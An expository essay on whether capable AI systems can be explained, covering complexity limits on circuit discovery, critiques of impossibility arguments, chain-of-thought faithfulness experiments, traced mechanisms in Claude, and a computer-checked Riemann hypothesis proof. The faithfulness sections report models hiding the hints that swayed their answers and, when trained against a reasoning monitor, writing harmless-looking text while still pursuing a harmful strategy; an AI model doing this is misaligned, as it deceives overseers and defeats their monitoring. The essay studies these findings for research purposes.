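A short explanation may exist but take too long to find. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-hard problem this quickly, and most researchers believe none exists. The obvious way to search for an explanation is to try every set of neurons, but each additional neuron doubles the work.

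Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied this theory to the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons, the simple networks that also form part of every transformer. One problem they studied is finding a circuit below a given size that produces the model's output by itself. For a single input, this is NP-complete, meaning it is hard to solve but easy to check, since anyone can run a proposed circuit and compare its output with the model's. If the circuit has to match the model on every possible input, the problem belongs to an even harder class, because checking a proposed circuit may require going through a vast number of inputs. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

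Finding a working circuit for one input is tractable if only one of its neurons has to be indispensable. A researcher can put the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. The network works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. The neurons left just before that point form the circuit. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests. The circuit may still contain many useless neurons, which Adolfi and colleagues think helps to explain why automatic searches often return circuits that are larger than necessary.

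These are worst-case results, so they rule out a fast method that works on every network, including contrived ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far points the other way. People also don't need the smallest circuit. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement are informative even if 150 would have been enough.

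Proving that something is irrelevant can be especially hard. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines how to check whether a system could lose one of its inputs without any change in its decisions. Two cases that differ only in that input but require different decisions are enough to show that the input is needed. Proving that it can be removed requires ruling out every such pair, and there is probably no fast way to do that for systems in general.

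Simas tested a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks with four possible values each. On 510 images it had not been trained on, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions. Over all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, 15 blocks were needed. Simas could establish this without running every image because the classifier was a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to an answer. Each endpoint of the tree covers a group of images, so Simas only had to compare the groups.

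### When one conclusion is harder to explain than the whole model

The optimistic claim was that people can explain single conclusions even if they cannot explain the mechanism. A natural way to explain a conclusion is to give a sufficient reason, a set of facts about the input that guarantees the output whatever the rest of the input is. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) was one of the first studies of how hard such reasons are to find. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), the 2020 paper showed that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which most people would consider a readable model.

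Bassan and colleagues also found a case in which explaining the whole model is easier than explaining one conclusion. In this case, a reason only has to make the output highly probable, not certain. Suppose the kitchen robot moves any cup that is empty or near the edge, and all four combinations are equally common. It has just moved a full cup that was near the edge.

| Facts known about the cup | Chance that the robot moves such a cup | Average agreement over all cups |
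|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% |
| Whether it is full | 50% | 75% |
| Whether it is full and whether it is near the edge | 100% | 100% |

The last column gives the chance, averaged over every cup, that two cups get the same treatment if they match on the known facts. For this one cup, learning that it is full makes the explanation worse before the second fact makes it better, so a search that adds or removes one fact at a time can go wrong. Adding a fact never lowers the average over all cups, and Bassan and colleagues use this to find a set with no superfluous facts in a reasonable time. Their method works for any model on a fixed set of examples, while the equivalent problem for a single conclusion remains NP-hard. But a list of the facts that matter overall does not explain how the model combines them.

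Single conclusions are much easier to explain if explanations are allowed to fail occasionally. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives a fast method for finding short, nearly sufficient reasons for most inputs to any model. The length of the reasons depends on how many facts the model's outputs require on average, not on how many facts an input contains. The method follows one path through an imaginary decision tree that approximates the model. A tree 20 questions deep can have a million endpoints, but any one conclusion depends on only 20 answers.

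This comes close to proving the optimistic claim, but the reasons are short only if the model's outputs depend on few facts on average. The proof also assumes that every combination of facts is equally likely, which is not true of facts about sentences or kitchens. And the reasons name facts about the input, so they don't identify the parts of the model that used those facts.

Allowing a small chance of error can make an explanation much shorter. Blanc and colleagues point out that one fact in the input may determine an output with 99% certainty, even when complete certainty would require every fact.

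### Circuits that come with a proof

Researchers can prove that some circuits are faithful, at least in small networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software that checks a property of a network over a continuous range of inputs instead of a sample. They joined each circuit to a copy of the full network, fed both the same image, and used the software to prove that the two outputs stayed close for every variation of the image within set limits.

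Circuits that looked faithful on samples often failed this test. Among circuits found by the usual method, 46.5% passed for a network that classifies small photographs and 19.2% passed for one that reads handwritten digits. When the researchers required a proof at every step of the search, all the circuits passed and were only slightly larger. Finding one circuit in the photograph network this way took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and the checking software cannot yet handle the largest models.

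They also show why it is hard to tell whether a circuit contains anything superfluous. Suppose a circuit has three parts, and two of them cancel each other out. Removing just one of these two changes the output, because nothing cancels the other, so each seems essential. But removing both leaves the output unchanged, because the third part produces it alone. Someone who tests parts one at a time would never discover this.

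### Yampolskiy's two claims

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, makes much broader claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. He defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. Both claims are only about perfectly accurate explanations of some decisions, so they could be true even if people could give very good approximate explanations of nearly everything a system did.

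His main example is a system that decides on mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100 facts and their weights would be useless to the applicant. An explanation that names only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. How serious the inaccuracy is depends on how much those 98 contribute together, which he does not show.

Yampolskiy then compares explaining a decision with compressing a file without losing information. Since no method can shorten every file, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the model itself. But the counting argument shows only that incompressible files exist, not that a trained system's decisions are among them. The second 20-bit model also shows how much even an imperfect summary can capture.

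He also argues from the limits of human minds. One is that short-term memory holds only seven items, though this limit matters much less to people with notes and software. He expects that people could not grasp ideas that require an IQ above 250, because no one has ever scored higher. This assumes that each idea requires some minimum score, but IQ tests rank people against one another and do not measure the difficulty of ideas.

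One of Yampolskiy's examples counts against his conclusion that no "non-trivial" explanation can be both accurate and understandable. He imagines a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A good player could follow that explanation. The example also shows that he is mostly discussing proofs that a decision was right, rather than explanations of what led the system to make it.

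Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, makes a more cautious argument based on limited human resources. He suggests that a program for the whole human mind would be so unlike ordinary software that people could not reasonably establish that it was correct and complete. This limit applies to checking an entire mind, so people might still understand much of one.

### What Gödel's theorem does and does not limit

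Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. In any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, some true statements about numbers have no proof. Cheng appeals to the theorem but overlooks that Gödel's argument works only because arithmetic can describe its own formulas and proofs. Programs can also describe themselves easily, and students learn to write ones that print their own complete code.

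Yampolskiy maps an AI system's decisions onto mathematical statements and explanations onto proofs. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements have no proof, so he infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the mapping may not preserve what the decisions are about. This defeats the argument, because every decision could equally be mapped onto a statement that does have a proof. When a neural network produces an output, a full record of its arithmetic proves that the network gives that output for that input. The record may be too long for a person to read, but Gödel's theorem does not concern the length of proofs.

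Arthur Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem is a more serious attempt to apply this kind of logic. It addresses whether humans could understand software with full human-level intelligence, if such software can exist. Unlike many earlier arguments from Gödel, it does not assume that people or machines are infallible. Charlesworth (2014) discusses software that may make mistakes and agents, natural or artificial, that try to deduce whether that software is correct. According to the passage Yampolskiy quotes, the theorem implies that no agent can understand itself by a "rigorous and deductive" standard. Charlesworth extends this limit to groups of people. His conclusion also depends on a thesis he takes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, so it does not follow from mathematics alone.

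Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns formal deduction about software as intelligent as the agent studying it. Engineers rarely understand anything this way. They test a system, change its parts and build an approximate picture of how it works, and the theorem doesn't rule out understanding of this kind.

A small example shows how such limits arise. Suppose an AI system predicts whether programs will ever stop, and can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Someone writes a program that queries the system about that same program, then runs forever if the answer is "yes" and stops at once otherwise. Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so a system that never answers falsely has to answer "I don't know", and the program then stops. A person who trusts the system never to answer falsely can predict that the program will stop, but the system cannot answer "yes" without making that answer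 false.

Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use related reasoning to prove that a system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, under strict definitions of the three. The result limits what the system can do, and in their example the person understands the situation better than the machine.

### Short rules with unpredictable results

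Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than running it. He studies rows of cells that follow simple rules. Under one such rule, Rule 30, a cell's next value is 1 if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. Wolfram argues that with rules like this, one generally has to compute all the earlier rows to learn a distant one. Cheng reports that Wolfram also argues that forcing machine learning to be understandable would prevent it from using the power of irreducible processes.

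Irreducibility limits prediction, which is one test of understanding. If a robot's planning were irreducible, an engineer could not work out its next move faster than a copy of the robot could. But the engineer could still know exactly how it plans, just as anyone can learn Rule 30 in a minute. An irreducible process may also have predictable averages, as Simon's building does when its rooms settle to one temperature. Showing that trained networks are irreducible in the respects people care about would require further evidence.

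### What each result covers

| Result | Inputs | Exact or approximate account | Who it limits or helps | What people are trying to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity gap (Rao) | All, with at least one error | Exact | Anyone, with any tools | Whole behaviour |
| Random tables (Rao) | Typical | Approximate | Anyone, with any tools | Whole behaviour of a random function |
| Small circuits (Adolfi and colleagues) | One, or all | Exact match to the output | Anyone, with any known computer method | One conclusion, or the mechanism |
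| Removing an input (Simas) | All | Exact | Anyone, with any known computer method | Which inputs matter |
| Reasons on fixed examples (Bassan and colleagues) | A chosen set | Approximate | People with computers | One conclusion (hard) or overall behaviour (tractable) |
| Short reasons (Blanc and colleagues) | Most | Approximate | People with computers | One conclusion |
| Proved circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | A range around chosen inputs | Within a set tolerance | People with computers | Part of the mechanism |
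| Unexplainability and incomprehensibility (Yampolskiy) | Certain decisions | Exact | Mainly one unaided person | One conclusion |
| Comprehensibility theorem (Charlesworth) | All | Exact, by deduction | Any person, group or machine | Correctness of the whole software |
| Gödel's theorem | Statements of arithmetic | Exact proof | Any one formal system | Neither a conclusion nor the mechanism |
| Irreducibility (Wolfram) | Typical, for some processes | Exact in detail | Anyone, with any tools | Future behaviour |

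Better software would not get around most of these limits, because they apply to computers as much as to people. They do not rule out understanding, because they concern perfect accuracy, the smallest possible circuit or methods that never fail. None of these results proves the pessimistic claim. That would require showing that, for the networks that training actually produces, there is no approximate account of the combining mechanism that people could use, even with tools.

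## Whether explanations of single conclusions are true

The optimistic half of the argument is that people can explain any single conclusion of a capable system, even if they never understand the whole system. A chatbot will already give reasons for almost anything it has just written, but an explanation supports the optimistic claim only if it is faithful, meaning that it names the real cause of the conclusion.

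### Four ways to get an explanation

Suppose the kitchen robot has moved a cup away from the edge of the counter. Its owner could get an explanation in any of these ways:

- A chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. The robot might write "the cup is near the edge and could fall, so I should move it" and then move the cup.
- An account given afterwards, when the owner asks why it moved the cup. The model produces this text as it produces any other, and nothing guarantees that it matches what happened earlier.
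- A list of the inputs that mattered. Weld and Bansal give the example of a program that judges whether a review is positive by adding up a weight for each word. It may use thousands of words, but anyone can look up a word's weight and see what leaving it out would do.
- The smallest change that would have altered the outcome, such as "if the cup had been four centimetres further in, the robot would have left it alone".

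Engineers can produce the last two by varying the inputs and watching the output. If they do this on the system itself, the explanation correctly describes what the output depends on, but not how the system works inside. For complicated models, they often build a simpler stand-in and explain that instead. Weld and Bansal warn that such an explanation always differs somewhat from how the real system operates.

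The model itself writes both its chain of thought and any explanation it gives afterward, so they need to be checked independently. They are also the explanations most people see.

### What a faithful chain of thought requires

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions. In its example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. The model writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 and the perimeter is 30.

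1. Each step has to matter. If someone changes the 13 to 16 and the model still ends with 30, that step had no influence.
2. The answer has to depend on the reasoning rather than on something else. If the prompt contains the false remark that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model answers 32 without mentioning the remark, its written steps are not the real reason.
3. The reasoning has to include every important cause, though not every internal calculation.
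4. The steps should be logically sound. This condition is looser, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

Researchers have mostly tested whether an explanation leaves out important causes of the answer and whether the answer depends on the explanation at all.

### Planting a hint

To test for omissions, researchers plant a cause of their own and see whether the model mentions it:

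1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes from B to C, they count the hint as having influenced the model. They discard all other cases.
4. They check whether the reasoning in the influenced cases acknowledges the hint.

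The result is

faithfulness rate = influenced cases that acknowledge the hint / all influenced cases

If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of those, the rate is 50/200, or 25%.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used a version of this test in which the correct option in the example questions was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, this lowered the accuracy of two early chatbots by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested two reasoning models (models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought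 were longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hint to save space.

Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six types of hint. Hints written into the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not predict the rate well, and mattered less than the type of hint. Two models with 32 billion weights each had rates of 56% and 81%.

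| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced cases that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

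The models were least likely to mention the two hints that apply social pressure. These are probably also the most common influences in real conversations, where users often say what they think the answer is.

These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. The figures above come from a language model that read each chain and decided whether the answer relied on the hint. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. This gave an overall rate of 82.6% and raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by the first method and first by the second. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. No single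 figure should therefore be treated as a given model's faithfulness. Still, by both methods, some models often left out what had changed their answer.

People who read only the final answer are even less likely to learn that the model used the hint. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but length may explain part of the gap, because a final answer is a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning.

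Some researchers think the hint test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without naming the hint, and gives examples in which a hint changed the written steps. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments for C, and it finds one and follows it. The written argument did lead to the answer, although the text omits what prompted the search. Such a chain meets the second of the four conditions but fails the third. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that admits using a hint may have invented the rest of its reasoning.

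### Falsifying a step

Experimenters can check whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing one of them. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) used a task in which the effect of any change is known exactly. A model has to track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the arrangement after each swap.

Suppose that before the last swap the boxes hold A, B, C, D, and the last swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2. The right answer is B, A, C, D. Just before that swap, the experimenter changes the written arrangement to A, C, B, D. A model that relies on its text will answer C, A, B, D, while one that has kept track internally will still answer B, A, C, D.

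The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion weights, followed the false step 16–18% of the time, and those with 14 billion did so 97–100% of the time. Small models often cannot do the task, which would lower their score whether or not they relied on the written steps. But even on problems where they had written correct steps up to that point, the smallest models followed the false step only about 40% of the time. The larger models depended on the text because they could not otherwise solve problems with four or more swaps. On those problems, every competent model scored at chance, one in 24, when it wrote nothing down.

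Most tasks do not force a model to write its reasoning down. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, falsified one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The kind of falsification made little difference. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, the error rate was 64.5%. A second model showed the same pattern. A third, which had extra training in reasoning, gave wrong answers less often.

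In the other cases, the model reached the right answer in spite of the false step. The text still contributed to the answer if the model noticed the error and corrected it in writing, but not if it silently ignored the error. Jia and Mu had trouble telling these apart. The share that counted as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave to the language model that sorted the cases. The rate of wrong answers did not have this problem.

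Jia and Mu see a dilemma in supervising models by reading their reasoning. On easy tasks the text reveals little about what the model is doing, and on hard tasks the text leads the model into error before anyone can intervene. But the result on hard tasks is encouraging for the optimistic claim, because an answer should depend on its explanation, and people most need explanations for hard conclusions.

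Which tasks are hard depends on the model. Earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, cited by Xin, found that larger models depended less on their written steps on many ordinary tasks. This is compatible with the box experiment if larger models can do ordinary tasks internally but still can't track a long series of swaps. As models improve, they will probably be able to do more without writing out the steps. The models in both experiments had at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current systems, which may already be able to do harder tasks without written steps.

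The method also has a weakness, as Barez and colleagues point out. An altered chain may be unlike anything the model would write itself, so the model may make a mistake because the text is strange, even if the altered step played no role in its normal reasoning.

### What makes written reasoning more or less faithful

Training can make models' explanations more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influence them significantly more often than other models do. In figures that Barez and colleagues quote from this work, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cues 59% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, did so 7% of the time. The paper's hypothesis is that rewarding models by fixed rules encourages them to be faithful.

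Training can also make a model's explanations less truthful. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that models rewarded for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor learned to write harmless-looking text while still carrying out the harmful strategy. According to Young, the Anthropic researchers similarly found that when training taught models to exploit hints, the models used the hints more and more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

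A correct answer is not evidence that the reasoning given for it is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between correctness and faithfulness across models and subjects, though models tended to be less certain of their less faithful answers. The length of the reasoning doesn't show that it is faithful either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

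Barez and colleagues think the transformer's design partly explains why a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. Many of the transformer's parts work at the same time, and several may lead to the same answer, but a written explanation can follow only one line of reasoning. A model asked for the square root of 144 may recall the fact, calculate it and match it to similar problems at the same time. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning would then not change the answer, because the other methods still give 12. This resembles the self-repair that complicates experiments on a model's internal parts. If they are right, a better-trained model could still leave most of its methods out of its written reasoning, although it might include the main one.

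### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Tests on text can show that an explanation is incomplete, but they usually can't show what the model did instead. To find that out, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which map how a model's features influence each other.

The model uses two routes at once. One makes a rough estimate. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit exactly. Features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The model then combines the results to get 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

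The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to get 95, which is the method taught in school. The researchers had also traced how the model computes the answer when the sum is worded as a question, as it was here, and they found the same features as in the bare sum.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe carrying, but it learned to add through weight adjustments that favored whatever method gave the right answers. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method.

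The model also uses the addition-table feature in tasks that don't look like addition. The feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

Other models also seem to add along parallel routes. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that splits a sum into several smaller ones. For 6 + 8, it separately computes the remainders when the total is divided by 2, 5, 10 and so on, which together identify the total. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating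 this helix.

Claude's explanation shows why 95 is the right answer, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict what happens when part of the mechanism fails. If an engineer disabled the features that handle last digits, the explanation would lead them to expect errors in both digits, because in the school method the tens depend on what was carried from the ones. If the traced account is right, the estimate should still work, and the model should still give an answer near 92.

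The model produced this account after giving a one-word answer. If it had first written out the carrying step by step, it could have used the written digits in later steps, and the same account might then have fairly described how it got the answer.

A chain of thought can also mislead. In another case from the same research, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer is 4. According to Barez and colleagues, the model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the internal trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

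Sometimes a model's explanation matches the mechanism that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with severe abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision, and explained that her condition looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt had not named the condition, but the trace showed that features for pregnancy and high blood pressure had activated features for preeclampsia, which supported the answer. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits another diagnosis it had represented.

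Another case was less clear. The patient was short of breath and had swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain, naming a heart condition as one reason. The listed symptoms gave only weak input to the model's features for that condition, and the researchers could not tell whether it had weighed the diagnoses against each other. In all these cases, tracing worked well enough to publish, so they show that both faithful and unfaithful explanations occur, but not how often each does.

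### Whether explanations inform people or persuade them

Researchers can ask one group of people to predict a system's behaviour with its explanations and another group to predict it without them. Asking both groups how confident they are helps show whether the explanations informed people or only persuaded them. Suppose both groups are right 70% of the time, but the group with explanations thinks it is right 85% of the time and the other group thinks it is right 70% of the time. The explanations have then made people overconfident without improving their predictions.

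Much of the psychology that Weld and Bansal review measures whether people accept a claim, not whether the explanation for it is true. People are happier with a computer's decision, and more likely to go along with it, if it comes with an explanation. Koehler found that explanations affect belief, and this effect is stronger when an explanation has the same form as earlier ones. A robot that justified every action with the same kind of sentence could therefore become more convincing over time without anyone getting better at predicting what it will do.

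Experts also rely on explanations that nobody has checked. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. It classified 21.7% as using the written reasoning as an account of what a model had actually done, so that their main claims would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The share was higher among papers on medicine (14 of 35) and autonomous robots (14 of 37), where mistakes are most dangerous. The overall share did not fall over the year the papers covered.

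### A taxi planner with three modules

Many systems combine different kinds of parts, and an explanation can be reliable for one part and missing for another. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) provides a form for recording such differences. The form records how reliable a system's explanations are and why, what is known about how the system works in general, and which questions it can answer about a particular case. These include why it did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do in another situation, and which changes would or would not alter the outcome.

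One of the six systems they assess plans journeys for a taxi. It has three modules:

| Module | What it does | What people can learn about a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Selects goals, using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | No explanation |
| Middle | Works out a plan to reach the goal, using a standard planning program | Reliable explanations, which developers put together by hand |
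| Bottom | Carries out the plan in small actions, using a deep neural network | No explanation |

Suppose the taxi stops for fuel on its way to a passenger at the station. The planner's records can show that it planned the stop because the tank was too low for the whole trip. People can trust these records because they come from the module that made the plan. But the planner is given its goal, so its records cannot explain why the taxi went to this passenger rather than another. They also cannot explain why the taxi braked sharply at a crossing, because the bottom module controlled the braking.

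Winikoff and colleagues recommend marking on the form which answers apply to which module. Without such marks, a true explanation of the plan could easily be mistaken for an explanation of the whole journey. Similarly, if the kitchen robot plans with readable statements but chooses its goals and moves its arm with learned networks, its answer about the cup may be true but cover only the planning.

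They also assessed ChatGPT as a travel adviser. It answered a wider range of questions about its suggestions for a trip to Wellington than they had expected, but they found no information on whether its answers reflected its actual reasons. In one exchange, they asked why it had not recommended an ice-cream café. It praised the café's gelato and location and suggested adding it to the trip, but gave no reason for having left it out.

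When testers cannot inspect a system's internal workings, Winikoff and colleagues suggest a test that uses only its behaviour. The tester looks for two situations in which the system acts differently, even though every fact in its explanation of the first action is also true of the second situation. Suppose a robot moves a cup and explains that the cup was near the edge. If it does not move another cup that is just as near the edge, something else must have contributed to the first decision.

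### When good reasons are enough

Claude's account of its sum misdescribed what happened but gave good reasons for the answer. A justification gives reasons to accept a conclusion, while a causal account describes what produced it. The optimistic claim is much easier to defend for justifications, because a capable model can usually find good reasons for a correct conclusion, however it reached that conclusion.

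For some purposes, people need only a justification. Anyone can confirm that 36 + 59 = 95 by carrying the 1, and a student can learn from that explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a medical system that reaches the right diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use that explanation to check the diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, because the doctor can judge the reasons without relying on the system. If the doctor can't check the reasons, the explanation only makes the diagnosis sound more convincing.

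People who want to predict how a system will behave, or to repair a fault in it, need to know what caused its conclusion, and a justification is not enough. The system that copies from similar cases may fail on an unusual patient, and someone reading its textbook reasoning would have no warning. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign, while its written reasoning reports that the road is clear. Engineers who believed that reasoning would look for a fault in detection, when the fault was in classification.

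Decisions about people often also require an account of what caused the decision. A model that helps decide legal cases may have learned a bias from its training data and still produce a sound legal argument for each decision. The argument might survive an appeal, while the bias would show up only if someone changed the person's background in the input and saw the decision change. For someone refused a loan, however, the most useful explanation may be the smallest change that would have led to approval, provided that it comes from testing the real system.

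People also give reasons that are not their real ones, but Barez and colleagues argue that models should be held to a stricter standard. First, others can often check what a person says against documents and other evidence, but people frequently use a model's reasoning without any such check. Second, training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its text, and people do not normally undergo anything similar. Third, researchers are entitled to inspect a model's activations but not a person's thoughts.

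People can monitor a model for misconduct without a full account of what causes its behavior. If a model writes down a plan to cheat on a test, a reader can stop it, even if the text leaves out nearly everything else that influenced the model. But harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model has no such plan, especially if developers have trained it to produce reasoning that looks harmless.

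## Proofs that computers have checked and people have not yet understood

A mathematical proof is the strongest kind of justification, because anyone who accepts the starting assumptions and follows every step has to accept the conclusion. People who accept a new theorem have usually followed those steps themselves or trust someone who has. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the most famous open problem in their subject even though no person had read it through.

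The problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It states that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is ½. The hypothesis implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value, as Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026).

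Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He had found it with Claude, and it also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. He published it only in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a computer checks every step, with no paper to explain it. The proof fills 175,187 files and runs to about 17 million lines. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

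This proof is a useful test because hidden workings can't be the reason if people still find it hard to understand. Every part is a text file that anyone can open, with an exact statement of what it establishes, and a computer has confirmed each one. This removes one of the usual obstacles to understanding a neural network, which is that nobody knows for certain where one part ends and the next begins.

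### What the computers checked

To prove on paper that the sum of two even numbers is even, it is enough to write 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). In Lean, the author also has to supply the definition of an even number and the rule for taking out a common factor. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. Most authors start from Mathlib, a library of such theorems that volunteers have built over years.

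Code can pass this check and still mislead people about what it proves. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof, eight days before the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the day after the release, answers all four:

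1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
3. Does it prove that statement, or only one that resembles it? Two independent programs compared the statements and found that they matched.
4. Does it exploit a fault in Lean? Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

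The last question became more pressing during 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Breitner came to write one of those two checkers. AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether a model might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 145 years to read it.

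Only the first question requires a person, and it requires very little reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = ½

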